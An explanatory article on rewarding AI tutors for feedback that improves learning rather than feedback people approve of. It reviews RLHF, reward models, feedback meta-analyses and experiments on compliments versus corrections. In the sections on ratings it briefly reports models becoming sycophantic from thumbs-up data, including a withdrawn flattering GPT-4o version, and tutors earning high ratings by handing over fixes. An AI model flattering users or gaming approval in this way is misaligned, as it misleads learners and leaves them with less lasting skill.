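# Training AI to give feedback that improves learning instead of feedback people like

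## How AI feedback is rewarded, and why approval and learning can differ

AI feedback is what a language model tells a person about their work, such as a comment on an essay's argument, a hint about a bug in a program, or a correction to a step in a proof. Developers shape this feedback by training the model with a reward signal, a number that is higher for some responses than for others. For general-purpose chatbots, this number usually depends partly on people's ratings of the responses. Some researchers now want to base it on educational evidence, so that training rewards feedback that helps people learn, whether or not they enjoy receiving it.

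In a 2007 review, the education researchers Hattie and Timperley gave a standard definition of feedback as information that an agent (a teacher, a peer, a book, the learner's own experience) provides about someone's performance or understanding. This includes hints, corrections and praise. Other writers include what the learner does with the information. *Feedback for student learning in higher education* describes feedback as a process in which learners generate information and use it to improve their work. By that definition, a comment that nobody acts on is hardly feedback. Hattie and Timperley's narrower definition is better suited to training models, because the model controls only the comment, but the other is a useful reminder that the same comment can help one reader and do nothing for another.

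AI research also uses "feedback" to mean information that people give a model, as in "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the usual name for training on ratings. The two meanings cause some confusion, and "rating" is the clearer word for what people give the model.

### How ratings become training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a model trained on example questions and answers to respond to requests. Next, they collect people's judgements of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its responses score well with the reward model.

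The judgements are often choices between two responses. *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) describes two such surveys, with 1,074 and 1,160 students, who received extra credit for taking part. Each student reread a quiz problem and their own written strategy for solving it, then picked the better of two AI comments on that strategy. A language model had written one comment for novices and the other for advanced students, and the two appeared in random order. The reason students ticked most often for their choice was "Helps me better understand the concept", which reflects their impression of how well they understood.

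Other systems ask for a thumbs-up or a score. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), students whose submission had failed could rate an AI tutor's response from 1 (misleading or wrong) to 5 (helpful, and everything fixed). They rated responses for about 38% of the sampled submissions. The researchers do not claim that perceived helpfulness reflects learning. One reason for caution is that a 5 requires the submission to work, which a tutor can achieve by handing over the fix.

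The reward model turns such choices into scores. In the usual version, which rests on a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, each response has a score *r*, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two comments have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring comment's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. During fitting, the penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the comment the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that comment one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Reducing the total penalty over many pairs raises the scores of comments with whatever features tend to win choices,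 and those features can include warmth or length as easily as accuracy.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy and heavy optimisation can raise it without improving the responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

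Developers have good reasons to use ratings. Lambert points out that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. People can also rate qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula. Professional raters are expensive (Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract), but a thumbs-up button in a popular product costs almost nothing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

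When raters compare two responses, they choose the one they prefer, but both may be wrong. Raters also favour responses that agree with them or flatter them, and training on their ratings can make a model sycophantic. Large developers combine approval with other signals, such as correctness and safety. Even so, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model in 2025, it named thumbs-up data as a likely contributor. Feedback on people's work poses a further difficulty, because even honest and careful raters give their ratings before anyone knows what the feedback has taught them.

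### Feeling, performance and learning

Suppose a student's program skips the last item in a list. A tutor could say the code is well organised and nearly there, supply the corrected line, or ask the student to work through the loop's final pass by hand. The praise may lift the student's mood, and the corrected line fixes the program. Working through the loop may take ten annoying minutes, but a student who does it has a better chance of finding the next bug like it alone.

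Feedback can change how people feel, how well they do now, and what they can do later without help. An immediate rating can reflect their feelings and some of their current performance, but not their later ability, which does not exist yet.

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Retention is keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer is applying it in situations that differ from the ones in training (Pan and Bjork, 2020). To measure learning, a researcher therefore has to wait, take away the help, or set a new task, and preferably do all three. The learning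 gain is the difference between a learner's unaided scores before and after instruction.

Approval and learning can differ even when the feedback is good. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) found that learners rated AI feedback above educators' feedback for clarity, motivation and satisfaction, and reported less mental effort with it, but learning was equivalent. Rewarding a model for high ratings would have pushed it toward the AI's style, even though the learning results gave no reason to prefer either style.

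### Why harder practice can teach more

Cases where performance and learning move in opposite directions are a bigger problem for ratings. Soderstrom and Bjork collect many of them. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group practised each kind in a block, and the other practised all four in mixed order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later.

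Roediger and Karpicke found a similar reversal with reading. Some participants read a passage twice, while others read it once and then tried to recall it without feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the recall group remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had initially recalled only about 70% of the text.

The studies of physical guidance come closest to tutoring. Baker had people practise tracking a target with a joystick, some with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. A tutor that supplies each next step resembles the person guiding the movements, and a score taken during practice would reward it.

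A theory that Bjork helped formulate in 1992 offers an explanation. It distinguishes how easily a memory comes to mind now (retrieval strength) from how firmly it is connected with other knowledge (storage strength). Practice builds more storage strength when retrieval strength is low. Rereading a page just after finishing it adds little because everything on it is still easy to recall, whereas recalling it after a gap takes effort and adds more. Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties", but they are desirable only if the learner can overcome them. A hint so cryptic that the student gives up teaches nothing, so rewarding feedback for difficulty alone would be no better than rewarding it for approval.

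Learners misjudge how much they learn under these conditions. British postal workers who spread their keyboard training over more days retained the skill better than colleagues who trained intensively, but they were less satisfied because they felt they were falling behind. In a study of painting styles, most participants said they had learned better from seeing each artist's work in one block, even after taking a test on which mixing the artists' work had produced better results.

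This research establishes that a learner's immediate sense of progress can be misleading, and an approval rating depends heavily on that sense. Most of the studies, however, looked at how to schedule practice and how well people recall simple material. They did not test written comments on essays or proofs, and they do not show that pleasant feedback is bad.

### Reading an effect size

Studies of feedback use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size, or *d*. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If students given a new kind of feedback average 63 points on an exam, students given the usual kind average 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = (63 − 60) / 20 = 0.15. The average student in the new group would stand at about the 56th percentile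 of the other group. With a standard deviation of 5, the same three points would give a *d* of 0.6. A negative *d* means that people did worse with the feedback, as was true of over a third of the effects in the best-known meta-analysis of feedback.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on an unaided exam after a five-month programming course in Taipei, which is realistic for a good result in a real school. They equate this with as much as six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That sounds large because test scores rise by only a fraction of a standard deviation in a typical school year.

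By the usual conventions, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 700 students in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.15, although good data on students' earlier scores can reduce that number. Chung and colleagues report that the ChatGPT studies in a recent meta-analysis had a median of 35 to 37 students per group. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about two thirds of a standard deviation or larger.

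### Three ways to reward learning

The cheapest replacement for approval is a rubric, a written list of criteria for good feedback, which developers can draw from educational research. A language model judge scores a comment on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write this sum as r = Σ w_k · s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. If locating the error has a weight of 0.5, giving a usable hint 0.3 and withholding the answer 0.2, a comment that locates the error and gives the hint but reveals the answer earns 0.8.

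*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies this to essays. Its researchers started with 92 pairs of essays and teachers' comments, kept the 50 best, and revised them with help from a model and experts. They then used a checklist and a model judge to score the quality of new feedback as a single reward. Once the checklist exists, scoring another comment takes one call to the judge. But the calculation doesn't include how learners respond to the feedback, so the reward is only as good as the research behind the criteria, the weights someone chose, and the judge's reading of the comment.

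Simulated students allow training to reward feedback for its predicted effect on a learner's response. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used a model that estimates whether a student will answer correctly after a given tutor message in a mathematics dialogue. The researchers averaged that probability with a rubric score, formed pairs in which one message clearly beat the other, and trained a small model on them with DPO. The predicted rate of correct replies rose to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Simulation is fast, and researchers can repeat it thousands of times without exposing anyone to bad teaching. However, the student's reply is only a prediction, and a correct reply in the next turn would show performance rather than learning. A simulation could include a delayed, unaided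 test, but that would require a trustworthy model of how people forget and transfer what they learn, which is harder to build. Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students their most significant limitation and say they could not get access to students on the necessary scale.

Measuring real learners' progress comes closest to the goal, provided that they take the test without help and late enough, but it is slow and expensive. Chung and colleagues worked with the city government and ten high schools, enrolled 1,047 students, analysed the results of 770 and hired outside graders for the final exam. Even then, an exam yields one score per student at the end of a term. Every lecture, exercise and comment along the way can affect that score, so it is hard to tell which comment helped.

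Chung and colleagues' algorithm chose the difficulty of each student's next practice problem based on a running estimate of the student's mastery. It updated this estimate using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts a problem had taken and how good the student's conversations with the chatbot were. Chung and colleagues used the exam to compare the adaptive course with a fixed one, not to guide the algorithm. Both groups used the same chatbot, and the algorithm did not optimise how the chatbot worded its feedback.

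## What meta-analyses say about which feedback helps

A developer who wants to reward an AI for feedback that improves learning needs to know which kinds of feedback do that. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, in which researchers convert the results of many studies to effect sizes and average them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. They then group the studies by some characteristic, called a moderator, such as whether the feedback included praise, and compare the averages. A list of strong moderators would be an obvious starting point for a rubric.

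### Feedback can make people do worse

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback almost always improves performance. Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in *Feedback Interventions*, trace this belief mainly to Thorndike and Ammons. Thorndike argued in 1913 that positive feedback rewards correct behaviour and negative feedback punishes mistakes, so both should improve performance. Ammons reviewed fifty years of research in 1956 and concluded that feedback increases learning and motivation. That review included Pressey's study of a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Ammons reported that the device usually improved learning, but ignored Pressey's finding that it reduced the learning of Russian vocabulary.

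Ammons also took people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. Kluger and DeNisi object that wanting feedback is not the same as wanting to improve. A developer who treats approval ratings as a sign of good teaching makes much the same mistake.

Kluger and DeNisi (1996) started with about 3,000 papers and reports for their meta-analysis, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, and kept 131. Each study had to include a control group, at least ten participants and a measure of performance. It also had to test feedback by itself, so that extra lessons or new materials could not explain the result. Many of the studies took place outside classrooms.

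The 131 papers yielded 607 effects, with an average *d* of 0.41. An effect of that size would put the average person who received feedback at about the 66th percentile of those who did not. But 38% of the effects were negative.

Some feedback made people perform worse. Small studies produce some negative results by chance even when a treatment works, but Kluger and DeNisi found that the effects varied far more than chance would explain. Their standard deviation was nearly 1, compared with the 0.3 expected from sampling error (variances of 0.97 and 0.09). If feedback had the same true effect of 0.41 in every study, chance would have pushed only about 9% of the results below zero. Bad news didn't explain the negative results either, since feedback about failure and feedback about success had similar effects on average.

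### Attention to the task and attention to the self

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, feedback intervention theory, assumes that people regulate their behaviour by comparing their performance with a goal or standard. Attention is limited, so they act only on the gaps they notice, and feedback changes which gaps they notice. It can draw attention to the details of the task, to the effort of getting it done, or to the self (what the result means for the person's ability, reputation or other goals). The theory predicts that feedback helps less as attention moves from the task toward the self, because thinking about oneself uses mental resources that the task needs and can trigger emotions that interfere with it.

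People can respond in four ways to a gap between their performance and a standard. Suppose a student hoped for a B on an essay but gets a D. The student may change their behaviour, by working harder or trying another approach. They may lower the standard and decide that a D is good enough. They may abandon the standard and stop caring about the course. Or they may reject the feedback and decide that the marker misread the essay. All four can make the gap less troubling, but only the first is likely to produce a better essay. Kluger and DeNisi expect people to choose extra effort when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they can succeed.

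Positive feedback can distract people too. Kluger's studies of emotional reactions, summarised by Kluger and DeNisi, found that the further feedback placed people above their standard, the better they felt and the more thoughts they had unrelated to the task. Thoughts about the task increased with distance from the standard in either direction. A rating taken at that moment would reflect how good people felt, not how distracted they were.

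Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by comparing studies whose feedback or tasks differed in ways that should affect attention. They used a reduced set of 470 effects, averaging 0.38. Even in this set, 32% were negative. The table gives the average effect for each condition, with the number of effects in brackets.

| Characteristic | Average effect | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
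| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | Does not give it | 0.25 (197) |
| Feedback describes change since the last attempt | 0.55 (50) | Does not describe it | 0.28 (380) |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 (80) | No praise | 0.34 (358) |
| Feedback is designed to discourage | −0.14 (49) | Not designed to discourage | 0.33 (388) |
| High threat to self-esteem | 0.08 (102) | Low threat | 0.47 (170) |
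| Complex task | 0.03 (107) | Simple task | 0.55 (114) |

Praise and discouragement were both associated with poor results. This fits the theory, because both can turn people's attention to themselves. A comment about what has changed since the last attempt keeps attention on what the learner did differently. Goals also seem to help. Feedback had an average effect of 0.51 when people had difficult goals and 0.30 when they had easy ones or just had to do their best. Kluger and DeNisi recommend using feedback only in combination with goal-setting, because a clear goal directs attention to the task.

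Feedback from a computer had a larger average effect (0.41) than other feedback (0.23). Perhaps people found it less personal. If so, the advantage may not carry over to chatbots, which converse with people and compliment them in a way that the computers of the time did not.

In the first row of the table, Kluger and DeNisi compared feedback that supplied the solution with feedback that did not. Hattie and Timperley mislabelled this row when they reproduced the results, presenting 0.43 as the effect of telling people that an answer is correct and 0.25 as the effect of telling them that it is incorrect. They concluded that feedback works better when it concerns correct responses, but Kluger and DeNisi had found no average difference between positive and negative feedback. A developer who followed the mistaken version would train a model to dwell on what students already get right. The studies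 supplied solutions as feedback on work people had already done, so the correct version does not justify giving students the answer to a problem they have yet to try.

The last row shows that feedback on complex tasks had almost no effect on average, which is discouraging for anyone who wants AI to comment on essays, proofs or large programs. Kluger and DeNisi find it ironic that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from the usual kinds. However, their idea of complexity was crude. One of their examples is remembering fifteen cues instead of five, which has little in common with organising an argument. They also admit that they have no theory of which differences between tasks matter, and cannot explain why feedback should affect playing tennis and managing employees differently.

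### Four levels of feedback

Hattie and Timperley used this research and much other work to build a model for teachers. In their view, effective feedback answers three questions: what the goal is, how the learner is doing, and what to do next. The answers can address any of four levels. Task-level feedback is about the product, as in "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles." Process-level feedback is about how the learner produces the work, such as advice to revise their descriptions so that the reader can follow the nuances. Self-regulation feedback helps learners monitor themselves. For example, a teacher might remind a student that they already know what the opening of an argument needs, and ask them to check their first paragraph for it. Self-level feedback is about the person, as in "You are a great student."

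Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback about the self is the least effective. They consider feedback about process and self-regulation powerful for deep understanding and mastery, and feedback about the task powerful when learners can use it to improve their strategies or monitor their work. They suggest that feedback works best when it moves learners from the task to the process and then to regulating themselves.

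The evidence on praise that Hattie and Timperley review is fairly consistent. A meta-analysis by Wilkinson found an effect of only 0.12 for teachers' praise. Yet most students want praise. In a survey by Sharp, 26% of adolescents wanted teachers to praise their achievements loudly and publicly, 64% preferred quiet praise, and only 10% preferred the teacher to say nothing. Praise can also backfire. In studies by Meyer and colleagues, older students took praise after a success as a sign that the teacher thought they had little ability. Hattie and Timperley expect praise to help more when it tells learners something about their effort or how they did the task, though they describe its effect as still limited.

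Praise's poor results have two possible explanations, which would lead to different rewards. One is that praise contains little information, so a model could add "Great work!" to a useful comment without harm. Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that praise draws attention to the self, so adding it could spoil the comment. An experiment by Butler in 1988 favours the second explanation. Students who received only comments made learning gains, but those who received marks, praise, or comments with marks did not, so the marks seem to have cancelled the benefit of the comments. This is only one experiment, and marks differ from friendly sentences, but it is a reason to judge the whole message instead of giving separate points for each good part.

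Even accurate feedback on the task can be too narrow. Hattie and Timperley cite work by Thompson in which students improved on the questions they got feedback on but did not apply what they had learned to other questions. In a study by Simmons and Cope, students used the programming language Logo to try to rotate a "turtle" on a screen. With very specific feedback after each attempt, they could not build up an estimate of the rotation in successive steps, but with less immediate feedback, they developed strategies that took in more of the problem. Similarly, a tutor that corrects every line of a program might improve the program quickly but leave the student doing less of the thinking.

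The model's claims about process feedback have less support than its four neat levels suggest. Only six of the effects that Kluger and DeNisi collected concerned feedback on process. Hattie and Timperley drew on other research for this part of their model, including work by Balzer and colleagues on feedback about how cues relate to outcomes, but they did not test the four levels against one another.

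### Does more information help?

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) is the largest recent attempt to compare different kinds of feedback. It combines 435 usable studies from 32 earlier meta-analyses, with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 without 35 extreme results.

Wisniewski and colleagues then grouped the feedback by how much information it gave. Rewards and punishments, which tell learners little beyond whether someone is pleased, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically tells learners whether they are right and gives the correct answer, had an effect of 0.46. What the researchers call high-information feedback had an effect of 0.99. They conclude that students benefit greatly when feedback explains what mistake they made, why they made it, and how to avoid it next time.

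An effect of 0.99 would move the average student to about the 84th percentile of the comparison group, far more than most educational programmes achieve. But there are reasons to doubt that an AI tutor could achieve a similar effect by explaining more. The figure comes from only 42 effects. Wisniewski and colleagues relied on the studies' abstracts to classify the feedback, and an abstract may not describe what a teacher wrote or said. They could assign a type of feedback to only 319 of the 959 effects that remained after they removed the extreme ones.

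The category also combines several kinds of feedback. Its definition requires corrective feedback plus information to help learners regulate their attention, emotions or motivation. But when the researchers discuss their results, they describe feedback on the task, on the process, and only "sometimes" on self-regulation. A developer cannot tell which kind to reward, or whether the benefit comes from combining them.

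Results within the category varied widely as well. A common measure of such variation is *I*², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what sampling error would produce. Its formula is

*I*² = (*Q* − *df*) / *Q*

*Q* is the sum of the results' squared distances from their average, each divided by that result's sampling variance. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of results minus one, which is roughly what *Q* would be if the results differed only by chance. For the 42 high-information effects, *Q* was 157.12 and *df* was 41, so *I*², which is (*Q* − *df*)/*Q*, was about 74%. For corrective feedback, *I*² was 81%. The amount of information in a comment therefore leaves most of the differences between studies unexplained.

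In contrast, an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues, described by Hattie and Timperley, found that the simplest feedback led to the best later performance. Readers answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. Some received only the correct answer, others also received explanations of why the wrong options were wrong, and some were shown the relevant part of the text. Kulhavy and colleagues suggested that discussing the wrong answers might have made them easier to remember. Readers who were confident in their answers made good use of the feedback however complex it was, so the right amount of information may depend on how much the learner already understands.

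### Smaller effects in recent school studies

Half of the effects in Wisniewski and colleagues' collection come from studies published before about 1985. *The Impact of Feedback on Student Attainment* (Newman, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reviews newer studies and gives a much lower estimate of feedback's effect. It covers pupils aged 5 to 18 and includes only studies from 2000 onward in which feedback was the whole intervention. Of the 51 studies included, with about 14,400 pupils in total, 40 assigned pupils to groups at random.

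Among the studies with a low or moderate risk of bias, Newman and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.25), measured in Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* slightly corrected for sample size. That would move the average pupil to about the 57th percentile. Some of the comparison groups received their school's usual feedback, so these studies partly measured the benefit of changing feedback rather than of receiving any. The difference from earlier averages therefore does not prove that feedback has become less effective. Developers usually need to know the benefit of changing feedback too, since an AI tutor will have to do better than the comments students already get.

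The results still varied more than chance would explain, with an *I*² of 44%, and Newman and colleagues warn that their average may not be a useful guide to the general effect. They saw signs that the effect differed by age, subject and type of feedback, but had too few studies in each group to draw firmer conclusions. Most of the interventions combined feedback on the outcome with feedback on the process or strategy. Only two gave no feedback on the outcome, so the review provides little evidence about which component produced the effect.

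Newman and colleagues carried out their review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that advises schools. In its guide for teachers, the foundation estimates that feedback adds six months of progress. Evidence for Learning's *Feedback*, an Australian version of the same guide, draws on 155 studies and lowers its rating for the security of the evidence by one point because many were not randomised trials. The six months and the 0.17 come from different collections of studies, and a reader who sees only the first figure would expect far more from better feedback than Newman and colleagues' stricter review supports.

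Good evidence is harder to find at universities. Morris, Perry and Wardle (2021) reviewed research on feedback in higher education and found little high-quality evidence on cause and effect. Results were mixed for praise, grades and feedback delivered by technology.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Context, Content, and Task Factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found more favorable results for digital feedback, with an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions. Even just telling learners whether an answer was right worked better than no feedback. The effect depended on what the feedback focused on, the subject, the type of assessment and how much control learners had. A combination of these and other factors, including a focus on process, accounted for the differences between studies. This is better evidence for process feedback than Kluger and DeNisi had, but it also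 implies that the same comment could deserve a different score in a different course.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Compare to Human Feedback* (Kaliisa and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. The difference in performance between AI and human feedback was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That range includes both no difference and a difference larger than the effect of feedback in Newman and colleagues' review. The paper also compares only sources of feedback, so a tutor trained to please and a tutor trained to teach would both count as AI.

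### Criticism of the averages

Hattie and Timperley reported an average effect of 0.79 for feedback, nearly five times the 0.17 in the stricter school review. Their figure combined at least twelve earlier meta-analyses, whose results ranged from 0.12 for teachers' praise to 1.24 for feedback in special education. It was part of *Visible Learning*, Hattie's project to rank the factors that affect achievement by their average effects. The project has had a large influence on schools.

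Critics objected to averaging meta-analyses in this way. Each meta-analysis counted equally, however many studies or students it contained, and a study that appeared in several of them counted several times. The method also assumed a single true effect, although the studies covered very different learners and kinds of feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues, including Hattie, acknowledged these problems and designed their 2020 analysis to fix them. They removed duplicate studies, weighted each effect by its precision, and allowed the true effect to vary between studies.

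In one of the earlier meta-analyses, on music as a reward for good work or behaviour, Standley reported effects as large as 11.98 from a single small experiment. An effect that large would put the average student in one group almost twelve standard deviations above the average in the other. The original article on the experiment gave no standard deviations, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how Standley had arrived at the figure.

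Their reply to the critics is partly a defence. For 21 of the 24 earlier meta-analyses they could check, the old and new estimates had overlapping confidence intervals. They attribute most of the drop from 0.79 to 0.48 to leaving out studies that had missing data or did not concern education or learning. They also argue that averaging very different studies is a legitimate first step, provided that researchers then ask why the results differ instead of only quoting the average.

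The corrected average still has problems. Studies that compared students before and after feedback had an average effect of 0.63, while those with a control group had an average effect of 0.42. Students usually improve somewhat over time anyway, so before-and-after comparisons can include improvement that feedback didn't cause. Journal articles also reported larger effects (0.49) than dissertations (0.36), and the pattern of results in the journals suggested that small studies with disappointing findings were missing. The dissertations showed no such pattern. Researchers and editors seem to have been less willing to publish studies in which feedback failed.

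Newer research on AI has the same weakness. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a study of 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme variation between studies. The study covers AI in education generally, not only feedback, but its findings are a good reason to be wary of large average benefits reported for AI tutors.

Moderator comparisons are also open to confounding, which better averaging cannot remove. Researchers can randomly assign people within an experiment to feedback or no feedback, but nobody randomly assigned whole studies to use praise or give long explanations. Studies with high-information feedback may also have had more skilled teachers, easier tests or longer courses, any of which could have increased the effect. The moderator results are useful for deciding what to test next, but they are much weaker evidence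 that adding a particular feature to a comment would improve it, which is the assumption behind rewarding an AI for that feature.

### Does specific feedback on the task help?

Teachers and developers often condense this research into the advice that feedback should be specific and focus on the task. The advice to focus on the task has reasonable support. Praise, discouragement and threats to self-esteem were all associated with smaller effects in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, and Butler's experiment suggests that marks can undermine good comments. But Kluger and DeNisi did not measure where people directed their attention. They inferred it from features of the feedback and the situation, so other explanations remain possible.

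The evidence that more specific feedback works better is weaker. Thorndike's theory implied that it should, but Kluger and DeNisi report that some of the data contradict this. Other researchers proposed that a moderate amount of detail works best, but support for that was also inconsistent. A specific comment may locate an error precisely, supply the exact correction, or explain the misunderstanding behind it. Wisniewski and colleagues' results favour explanation, while the Logo study gives reason for caution about precise feedback on every attempt. A rubric with a single criterion for specificity would reward all of these equally.

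The effect of a comment also depends on what the learner already knows. Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback works best when it addresses a mistaken idea, and that a student who lacks the basic knowledge needs more teaching instead. They cite research by Kulhavy and Stock showing that feedback helped most when people were confident of a wrong answer, because they spent longer studying the correction. People who were unsure of a wrong answer largely ignored the feedback. An accurate correction could therefore help one student but not another who made the same error.

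The best time to give feedback varies with the difficulty of the question. Hattie and Timperley cite a study in which Clariana and colleagues compared immediate and delayed feedback on questions about a series of lessons. Delay made almost no difference for easy questions (an effect size of −0.06), but it helped with medium questions (0.35) and helped more with hard ones (1.17). Clariana and colleagues suggested that hard questions require more thought and that a delay gives students time for it. Chatbots normally answer within seconds, and a score based only on the text of the comment would not reflect whether the student should have waited.

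The most serious gap is that most of the effects in the 1996 meta-analysis were on performance, often during the task itself. The research on practice shows that help that improves performance can leave people with less lasting skill. In their 1998 article, Kluger and DeNisi deal mostly with how feedback affects motivation and leave aside its effects on learning processes, though they mention in a note that researchers had found feedback harming learning in judgement tasks and motor skills. The result for supplying the correct solution deserves particular caution, because a person who has just seen the solution may do well on the next attempt but be unable to solve a similar problem a week later.

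Of the scoring criteria these results suggest, a penalty for praising or belittling the person has the strongest support. Criteria that reward explaining an error and suggesting a next step are plausible, but their weights would be guesses. Kluger and DeNisi advised people who use feedback to test whether it works. For a tutor, that would mean checking what students can do later without its help.

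## Experiments that measured both what learners liked and what they learned

The meta-analyses compare kinds of feedback by how well people did afterwards. To judge whether approval is a good reward signal, researchers also need to know how much the same people liked the feedback. A few experiments, mostly in medical schools, measured both.

### Compliments and corrections

Medical students often say they are dissatisfied with the feedback they get. Medical schools have tried to improve it by training their teachers, and have mostly judged the results by whether students were more satisfied. *An investigation of medical student reactions to feedback* (Boehler, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) tested whether satisfaction is a good measure of feedback quality.

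The researchers recruited second- and third-year students at Southern Illinois University and filmed each one trying to tie a two-handed surgical knot. An expert then gave everyone the same lesson, and the students tied the knot on film again. The researchers randomly split them into two groups, and the expert watched each student practise. One group heard scripted compliments, such as "great job" and "outstanding". The other group heard one or two specific suggestions for fixing their mistakes. Everyone then tied a final knot on film and rated their satisfaction with the instruction from 1 (very poor) to 7 (truly exceptional). Three faculty members scored the films from 0 to 32 without knowing which group each student was in.

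| Average | Compliments | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the lesson | 5.82 | 6.45 |
| Score after the lesson | 15.39 | 15.87 |
| Score after the comment | 17.00 | 21.98 |
| Gain after the comment | 1.61 | 6.11 |
| Satisfaction | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The lesson helped both groups equally. Afterward, the corrected students improved a great deal. The complimented students were more satisfied, but their gain was small and could easily have been due to chance.

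Suppose a developer trains a model that can make only these two kinds of comment, and let *p* be the share of its comments that are compliments. If the reward is satisfaction, the average reward is

6.0*p* + 5.0(1 − *p*) = 5.0 + *p*

This is highest when *p* = 1, so training would push the model to give only compliments. If the reward is the gain in skill, the average is

1.61*p* + 6.11(1 − *p*) = 6.11 − 4.50*p*

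This is highest when *p* = 0, so training would push the model to give only corrections. If satisfaction were the reward, students would lose 0.45 points of skill for each 0.1-point gain in satisfaction.

The two differences are also about equally large. If the groups were roughly the same size, the published test statistics imply that compliments raised satisfaction by about 1.05 standard deviations and corrections raised final scores by about 0.99. If scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen complimented student would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen corrected student about 77% of the time, and the corrected student would tie the better knot about 76% of the time. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more certain that students prefer compliments.

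Only 33 students at one school provided data, and they tied the final knot right after the comment, so their scores show how well they performed at the time, not how much they retained. Boehler and colleagues also kept the corrections short so that both groups got the same amount of the expert's time, and they suspect this made the corrections less satisfying. Few teachers would say nothing but "outstanding", so the experiment shows what happens at an extreme. Boehler's team thought the best response would probably combine compliments with corrections.

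### Kind words and useful information

In *Feedback Versus Compliments Versus Both in Suturing and Knot Tying Simulation*, Tieken, Kelly and colleagues (2024) taught 31 students to stitch and tie knots, then gave each student constructive comments, compliments or both. The median skill score rose from 11.25 to 19.75 with constructive comments and from 11.75 to 21 with both. With compliments alone, it went from 13 to 14, which was not a significant change. Students who got both rated their enjoyment of the task at a median of 10, compared with 8 in each of the other groups.

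In this trial, a reward based on enjoyment would have favoured the combination of compliments and constructive comments, which taught at least as well as anything else. But it would not have favoured constructive comments alone over compliments alone, although only the constructive comments improved students' skill. Adding compliments did not noticeably reduce the benefit of constructive comments, as adding marks seems to have done in Butler's 1988 experiment. But with about ten students in each group, the trial could have missed a modest harm.

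The way a teacher words a correction can also affect both outcomes. In a Dutch trial, 59 first-year medical students learning to examine patients' hearing received either positively or negatively framed feedback. The students who received positive framing were more satisfied, and they performed better both at the start and two weeks later. Framing accounted for about 43% of the variation in satisfaction but only about 10% in performance, so satisfaction exaggerated the difference in performance. The researchers wanted further studies to confirm that the framing was responsible.

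Zahid, Hong and Young (2017), in *Surgical Supervisor Feedback Affects Performance*, gave a surgeon scripts of positive and negative remarks to use while medical students helped close a simulated wound. Between their first and second attempts, students who heard positive remarks became 39 seconds faster on average, while those who heard negative remarks became 4 seconds faster. The groups did not differ significantly in errors or in their speed on the second attempt. Students in the negative group felt intimidated but asked the surgeon how to improve. Those in the positive group did not ask, and some said they felt "babied". Each group had only five students, and the positive group started out slower, so it had more room to improve.

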